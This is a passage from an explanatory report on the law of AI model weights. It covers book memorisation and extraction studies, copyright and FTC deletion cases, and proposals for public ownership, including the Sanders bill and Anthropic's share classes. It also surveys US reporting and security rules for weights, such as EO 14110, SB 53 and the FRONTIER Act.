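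The results varied enormously by book and by model. For each of two books, the table gives the share of the text in passages at or above three probability levels. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in one of the suits against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
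| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Defendants often cite such averages, which are accurate but don't show how much of a particular author's book a model has memorised. Memorisation also varies among models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for one from Alibaba. Repeated copies of a text in the training data make memorisation more likely, and developers can remove many of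 them.

The researchers then tried to extract a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and gives the same answer every time. The model produced all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Beyond the opening words, the researchers supplied only the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This was an extreme case. For most of the 200 books, most models reproduced little or nothing.

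These figures are probably too low, because better methods keep extracting more text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of prompt, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed that closed models memorise too, extracting long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial systems. They needed jailbreaks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for the models of late 2026, because memorisation depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

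### What courts and the Copyright Office have decided

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A file of weights could therefore qualify without looking like a book. But a model may produce the book on one try and something else on the next, which makes the definition hard to apply. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. A work that takes thousands of attempts to extract would probably not count.

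This test fits the evidence well but would be awkward to apply. As Lemley and Cooper acknowledge, a passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be by far the likeliest continuation, in which case beam search finds it on the first try. A model could therefore go from lawful to infringing because somebody published a better extraction technique, although its weights had not changed. (Lemley has also represented AI companies in some of the main cases, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

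In a May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, the Copyright Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so any protected expression that a model has memorised is fixed there too. On that view, someone who copies the weights may infringe even if they took no part in the training. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case for this, and its view doesn't bind the courts.

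US courts have mostly dealt with the broad claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. They have generally rejected it because a derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original. In 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical" in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Another California judge dismissed a similar claim by artists against Stability AI that year, but in 2024 he let an amended version proceed, reasoning that a work could be present in a model as a mathematical representation. He was ruling on the pleadings, before any evidence. No US court has yet decided whether a model that demonstrably memorised a work is a copy of it.

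Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that training them was fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic filtered the outputs. So even if a court finds a copy in the weights, the developer may have a good fair-use defence, at least when it keeps the weights private.

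That defence may be weaker for open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues note that a closed model's weights are an intermediate step towards its outputs, but a company that publishes or sells weights is distributing the copy itself. Neither they nor Lemley and Cooper see a good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, though Lemley and Cooper think a strict reading of the law does so.

Chhabria also ruled for Meta on fair use in 2025, though he thought that training would often be unlawful if plaintiffs proved it harmed the market for their work. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" by the other side. The plaintiffs also had little evidence of memorisation. Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to extract training data had produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Cooper and colleagues, however, found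 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be true because the researchers tested short passages one at a time, but a future plaintiff could bring much stronger evidence.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on September 29 that ROSS, a legal-search start-up, had no fair-use defence for training on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and its system returned passages from judicial opinions without writing any new text. The appeal concerned the headnotes' originality and fair use, so the court did not have to decide whether the trained system contained the headnotes.

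The Justice Department has sided with developers. On September 1, 2026, it told the court hearing the main copyright cases against OpenAI that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use, and that courts should judge training separately from any infringing outputs (Sag 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). This separation is less helpful for weights, because they are both the result of training and the source of the outputs. The cases were then moving towards summary judgment (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). In early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams 2026) still described the law on training as unsettled.

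Two European courts were the first to address whether model weights contain copies of training material, ruling within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced for users. OpenAI appealed. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. The judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Munich court considered lyrics that the models could reproduce, while the London court considered images, a different model and different evidence. Lemley and Cooper's functional test could produce both results.

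### Damages and destruction

An author who wins a copyright case can recover actual losses plus any of the infringer's profits attributable to the infringement, or choose statutory damages instead, which can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B could mean a million infringing distributions of *Harry Potter*. Even then, statutory damages would depend on the number of works infringed rather than the number of copies, because a plaintiff gets one award per work from each infringer.

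Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, the largest known copyright payout in US history according to LexisNexis. The remaining claims were about Anthropic keeping pirated books in a library, which Alsup had not excused. The settlement came to about $3,000 per book and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not any model.

Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a court impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending and order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition" in its final judgment. Both powers also cover moulds, master tapes and other articles used to reproduce infringing copies. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a model which has produced infringing text is like a master tape, without first proving that the weights are themselves a copy. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates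 its work.

Destruction of a model is a discretionary remedy, and a court would have good reasons to refuse it. A judge would weigh the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and is used mostly for lawful work, against the share of the plaintiff's material that it memorised. The Justice Department's intervention suggests that the government would also oppose such an order. If the model had been published, the order would miss most of the copies. Lemley and Cooper describe completely removing only the offending works as very difficult and perhaps impossible, with unpredictable effects on the rest of the model. Filtering the outputs is easier, but it works reliably only for a closed model.

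### Deletion orders over personal data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it said had misled users about its face recognition, used their photographs to develop the technology, and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

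The FTC required deletion of these models because of how the companies had obtained or used the data. It did not have to show that the models had memorised anybody's face or body weight, so the debate about compression, which is central to the copyright claim, hardly matters here. That makes the remedy potentially much broader. If a developer had wrongly obtained even a small part of a frontier model's training data, the same reasoning would require deleting the whole model.

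No US court or agency appears to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model. Everalbum and WW lost narrow products that they could rebuild with properly collected data. Both companies agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. A frontier developer would almost certainly contest such an order because it would have far more to lose.

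Individuals can't bring these cases because only the FTC enforces the FTC Act. State law gives them a little more control over their data. Since 2025, California's consumer privacy law has expressly recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians can ask a company to delete information it collected from them, but the law excludes much publicly available information, and developers get most of their training text from public sources. A company that agreed to such a request would also face the same difficulty in removing one person's details from the weights.

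### Whether any of these claims amounts to ownership

Authors and data subjects don't become part-owners of the weights when a model is trained on their material. Joint authors share a copyright only if they intended to merge their contributions into a single work, and a novelist whose book ended up in the Books3 dataset had no such intention. Even if the weights were a derivative work, the author wouldn't own them, because an author can stop other people from adapting a book without permission but doesn't come to own the adaptation. The author keeps the copyright in the book, and whether anyone has a copyright in the weights is a separate and doubtful matter.

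The wording of section 503 could, in theory, let a judge give a publisher a copy of a model. When Congress added "other reasonable disposition" in 1976, the House committee explained that a court could have infringing articles sold or delivered to the plaintiff. But a judge seems very unlikely to do this with a model, since the publisher's work would make up a tiny part of the weights and the other authors in the training data would have equally good claims. A share of profits is more plausible, but the law limits it to profits that come from the infringement, and tracing those to one book among trillions of tokens would be very hard.

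In practice, these claims are therefore valuable as leverage. A developer facing large damages, or even a small chance of losing a model, has a reason to buy a licence or settle, and the parties can agree on terms that no court would impose. In March 2025, a federal judge approved such a settlement between the facial-recognition company Clearview AI and people whose photographs it had scraped from the web. Because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, the settlement gave them a 23% stake in the company, with the stake then worth an estimated $52 million. They received a share of the company's value but no rights over its face database or algorithms.

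## Should the public own frontier models or the companies that hold them?

The Clearview settlement gave people a share in a company's value but no say over its database. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a far larger public stake in the AI industry, with voting rights. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also favour some kind of public stake. None of the three has proposed that the public own any model's weights, though the press often calls all of this "public ownership of AI".

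### Four different proposals

A shareholder owns part of a company, and the company owns its assets. A government with half of OpenAI's shares would therefore have votes and a claim on any dividends, but no legal rights in the weights. To own the weights itself, the government would have to buy, seize or build the model. Governments can also fund the training of models that anyone may download. A company can also stay privately owned while a trustee with a duty to the public chooses some or all of its directors.

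| Proposal | Who owns the weights | Who has a copy | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shares in a developer | The developer | The developer and its hosts | The developer's board and executives, some of whom the government may choose |
| State ownership of the weights | The government | The government and its contractors | The government |
| Publicly funded open model | Usually the university or non-profit that trained it | Anyone | The funder, in advance, through the terms of the grant |
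| Private ownership with a trustee | The developer | The developer and its hosts | Directors whom the trustee helps to choose |

In this table, "owns" means holding whatever rights the law recognises, which may be very few for published weights. A government can also possess weights without owning them. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the model remained OpenAI's property.

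### The Sanders bill

Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. His office describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Each company would pay in new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. It would keep its cash and other assets, but each existing shareholder's stake would fall by half.

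The term "one-time" is slightly misleading because whenever the company later issued shares, including to its own staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number to keep the public's half from being diluted. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra stock to bring the Treasury's stake to 60%.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Those companies include developers and sellers of models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold that most US rules use. They also include companies that make AI chips, run large data centres or build advanced robots, so Nvidia, like OpenAI, would owe half its stock.

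This breadth explains the size of the fund, which is $7 trillion according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports "nearly" that much. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, together they are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), and by late October investors expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion. Half of both comes to less than $1.2 trillion, so most of the fund's value would come from other companies, some of which have no frontier weights.

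Congress could spend 5% of the fund's market value each year on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The text doesn't specify where the cash would come from. It bars payments that would require selling shares, but many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. The fund would have to sell some shares anyway, press companies to pay out money they would otherwise spend on research, or make much smaller payments.

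### What votes the public would get

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One seat would be for someone with experience in AI, and others would be for labour, privacy, fund management, and public safety or national security.

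With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. It would probably still win most contested votes, because the other shareholders would rarely all oppose it. Many technology founders keep control through special shares with extra votes. Because the fund receives half of every class of shares, a founder who had 60% of the votes before the tax would have 30% after it.

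The bill does not mention weights. Companies would still own and hold them, and the commission would receive no copy, no right to inspect them and no power to publish them. Executives and directors, rather than shareholders, normally decide whether to release a model, so the commission's influence would come mainly from the directors it chose.

The commission would have to place as many directors on each board as its shares allowed, which could be up to half. With half the seats, these directors could defeat a proposal to publish a model's weights, since a tied motion fails, but they couldn't force the company to publish them or block a decision that executives never bring to the board. Unlike ordinary company law, the bill would let them put public safety or worker welfare ahead of the company's profits without being liable to other shareholders.

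Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", meaning AI development, but one clause of his bill makes that harder. The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, their competitive conduct. The clause is presumably meant to prevent a government-run cartel, but it has no exception for safety. If the commission used its votes to delay new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, a company could argue that the commission had broken this rule. If it slowed only one developer, the others would move ahead.

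The bill would indirectly change who holds some weights. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two within 90 days, so Google's Gemini models would presumably go to a new company. The bill would also bar an AI company from having an owner with any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

### Trump, Altman and the bill's prospects

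Altman met with Sanders at his own request in early June. He said that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At OpenAI's June valuation, that stake would be worth about $42 billion, or a one-time $125 per American, and 5% of the votes would not be enough for the government to block company decisions.

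Trump said in early June that he would meet AI companies about giving Americans a stake in them. On June 22 he was still pursuing the idea and argued that it would make the public rich, Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'*. His administration had already taken shares in more than two dozen companies. The best known is Intel, where the Commerce Department converted a Biden-era grant into a stake of about 10%. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, put the stake's value in July at five times what the government had paid. The deal gives the government the gains but very little control, because it has no seat on Intel's board and votes with the board on most matters.

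Intel had a federal grant that could be converted into shares, but frontier developers have raised most of their money privately. Stan noted that no legal mechanism existed for a general public stake in them. A company could donate shares, but forcing it to hand them over would require an act of Congress and raise questions about the constitutional limits on taking property.

Sanders's bill is not law. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

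### The case for a public stake

The bill's findings call AI "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. This is largely right about how models are trained, but it is a weaker argument for this particular bill. Search engines and textbooks also depend on common knowledge, and few people think the public should own half of the companies that make them. People all over the world wrote the training data, while the fund would pay only Americans. Nvidia would also pay the tax, even though its chips aren't products of that data. And a payment of $1,000 to everyone would not settle the legal claims of individual authors. The argument supports giving the public some share of the gains, but it doesn't justify a 50% stake or voting rights.

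The argument from concentrated power is a better justification for votes. Wilkins and Tucker ask whether the public will have "any meaningful say" in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. Ordinary regulation gives the public some say, but it comes late, and Sanders argues that the industry's political spending frightens legislators away from it. A director sees plans before the company carries them out. However, the commission would itself concentrate power. Today, customers refused by one developer can go to another, whereas the commission would sit on the boards of all the large US developers at once.

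Supporters also want to share the gains if AI takes over much of the paid work that people now do. The bill's summary notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public wealth funds, although neither endorsed a 50% tax. Shares would let the public benefit earlier than a tax on profits would, because a company can be worth a trillion dollars while making little or no profit. They would also expose the public to losses. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if valuations fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the annual payments would still shrink, and people may have come to rely on them.

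### Objections

Adam Thierer makes the fullest case against public stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both replace competition with political decisions about which firms deserve support and which uses are acceptable. He sees dangers to speech as well as innovation.

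The concern about speech seems to me the more serious one for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult.

A government with directors at every large US developer could pressure those companies to change their models' answers about an election or a war, without passing a law that anyone could challenge. The bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, but this wouldn't cover a director's private requests, and no clause forbids the commission from seeking changes to a model's answers. Nonvoting shares would avoid most of this danger, but they wouldn't provide the democratic control that Sanders wants.

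The bill would also discourage investment, because the fund must still own half of a company after it raises new money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and the private shareholders holding $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, so the fund must own $55 billion. The new investors need $10 billion in shares, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. A company could borrow instead, but this would be a heavy expense for developers that need tens of billions of dollars for computing.

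The threshold would also lead some founders to stay small or start abroad, since a company with $201 million in AI receipts owes half of its ownership while one with $199 million owes nothing. Analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted offshoring. The bill treats many companies that move their headquarters overseas as American if they are still managed from the United States, but it can do little about companies that start elsewhere.

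Public ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest as a regulator. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still bail out a developer with other money. A safety rule that cut AI valuations by 10% would take $700 billion off a $7 trillion fund and about $100 off everyone's annual payment, and recipients would complain to their legislators. Keeping the commission separate from the agencies that write safety rules would help a little. Governments already have a milder form of this conflict, since they collect taxes from the companies they regulate.

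Thierer would use broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead of public ownership. This is probably the simpler way to share AI companies' profits once those profits are large, but it offers less to people who think regulation will always arrive too late.

### Nationalising the models

According to Thierer, people called for full nationalisation in the months after ChatGPT appeared and again in April 2026, when Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. The best argument for nationalisation is that a private board arguably shouldn't decide who gets to use weights that can help someone build a weapon or break into critical systems.

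The usual precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. The government had built the wartime atomic programme and already owned it, whereas private investors paid for today's frontier models. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations above would cost about $2.35 trillion, roughly a third of a year's federal spending.

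Taking only the weights would be cheaper than taking the company but would achieve less, because the developer's staff would keep the knowledge from its experiments. The government would have a model that rivals might overtake within months, and it would need the same staff to build the next one. It would also have no control over Kimi K3 or any other model whose weights people can already download.

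A government can build its own model instead. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more modest. The order directs the Energy Department to train models for science using its laboratories' data and supercomputers, and to set policies on who owns the results.

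### Publicly funded open models

Public money can also pay for models that nobody needs permission to use. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. The foundation's share was $75 million. The institute publishes its training data and code along with its weights, so researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

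The whole award would have covered three days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which came to nearly $9 billion, or about $49 million a day. A public project can save money by using techniques that others have already discovered, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier on this budget.

Switzerland offers a comparison. Two of its federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which gives

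6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

That is below even the Sanders bill's threshold, and about a sixteenth of the usual 10^26.

Other programmes pay for computers rather than models. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. A much smaller pilot began in 2024, with donated help from companies. California has set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

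Public models would give hospitals, universities and small firms an alternative to the large developers without putting a commission on any company's board. They would not give the public a dividend or any control over Claude or GPT, and much of the profit might go to the cloud companies that run the public models. A government that funded a frontier-level open model could never withdraw it once it was released.

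### Anthropic's shares and its weights

Anthropic's share structure, set out in its October 2026 filing to go public, shows how little control an owner of shares may have. The company has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Three of them matter most for control:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. All Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the vote.
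- Class F is a single share with no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide.
- Class T is also a single share with no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with one seat vacant in October, uses it to elect a majority of the board.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote.

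The founders together control 50.1% of the vote, so an investor who bought every Class A share would still lose any vote in which they were united. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but the same share of the vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

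*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion for Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock. Buying shares did not give any of these buyers a right to see, copy or use the weights. A 5% government stake in the same kind of stock would not give the government that right either.

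The trust has more influence over the weights than any outside shareholder, but its influence is indirect. It doesn't run the company, though it can replace directors who approve a release it considers reckless. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank. The trustees choose their own successors, so voters and elected officials have no part in selecting them.

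Outsiders also can't tell how secure the trust's power is. Lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could override it, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That was before the listing, and the trust has since gained the power to choose most of the board. But the trust agreement was still not public in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so outsiders can't check what it would take to remove that power.

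OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions that give elected officials some influence over the company. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to ask for changes if the structure keeps its shares from selling at a good price.

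Sanders's bill would affect Anthropic more than an ordinary share purchase would, because it takes half of every class of stock. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the Treasury. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% of the vote, the fund would have 25.05% from that class and 24.95% from Class A, for a total of exactly 50%. The trust and the commission would each hold one of the two Class T shares, which elect most of the board, and the bill has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

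## What must developers report about their weights, and how must they guard them?

Even an investor who bought every Anthropic share on the market might not learn where the company keeps its weights or who has a copy. Federal officials first tried to collect that kind of information under section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

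Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. They also had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights".

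The order set no standard for those measures, so a company with weak security could have complied by reporting it. The question about possession was still useful because each extra copy of the weights is another place they could leak from. Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that someone at one of its early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model in January 2024.

Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The general threshold was about five times higher, so it mostly covered models that did not exist yet.

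Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute. The Act is best known for letting the president require companies to fill government orders first. The executive order used section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

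Critics objected that a power to survey the defence industry did not authorise a permanent reporting duty for companies selling chatbots. The order's stated justification was the government's need to know whether it could count on safe and reliable AI for national defence. No court had to decide the question.

BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions, including who owned and held the weights and how the company protected them. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The proposal had no separate deadline for reporting a theft, so BIS might not have learned of a theft until the next round of answers.

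President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finished the rule. The order did lead to NTIA's 2024 study of open weights.

### The laws and bills that followed

By then, California had already failed to enact a stricter bill. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to put "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections around a large model before they began training it. Those protections would have had to suit the risk, including the risk from state-backed hackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

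Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe what they must promise in it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

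Other legislatures copied much of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in late 2025, as Capitol News Illinois reported, and lawmakers then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the first state AI law to require independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

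On July 23, 2026, six members of the U.S. House from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill came out of a larger draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte. The table compares these measures and uses "frontier developer" to mean anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

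| Measure | Who is covered | Published | Filed with officials | Security of weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | Companies training models above 10^26 operations | Nothing | Training plans, ownership, possession and protection of weights, test results | Report the measures taken | Revoked January 2025; BIS never finished the rule |
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Incident reports; full protocol on request | "Reasonable" protections before training | Vetoed September 2024 |
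| SB 53, California | Frontier developers; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Framework; report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Describe practices and follow them | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Frontier developers; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Framework; report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; statement of ownership | Describe practices "in detail" and follow them | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
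| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers; framework and audit only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Describe practices and follow them, with a yearly audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier developers; framework and audit only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; full copies of redacted documents; statement of ownership | Describe practices and follow them; Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | In committee; since revised |

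The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, compared with $500 million in one year under the state laws, so its framework and audit duties would reach companies that spend heavily but have modest sales. A company that has raised billions but sells almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, though it would have to report on new models and incidents. The July text also has a third tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate, whereas an ordinary audit would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework.

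Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By December, Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a revised version. The July text would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the revision sets no binding safety standards and judge it the least prescriptive of three serious federal bills, none of which is law.

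### What the public and officials would learn

All four later measures let developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Published frameworks will usually describe the general approach to protecting weights but not the details.

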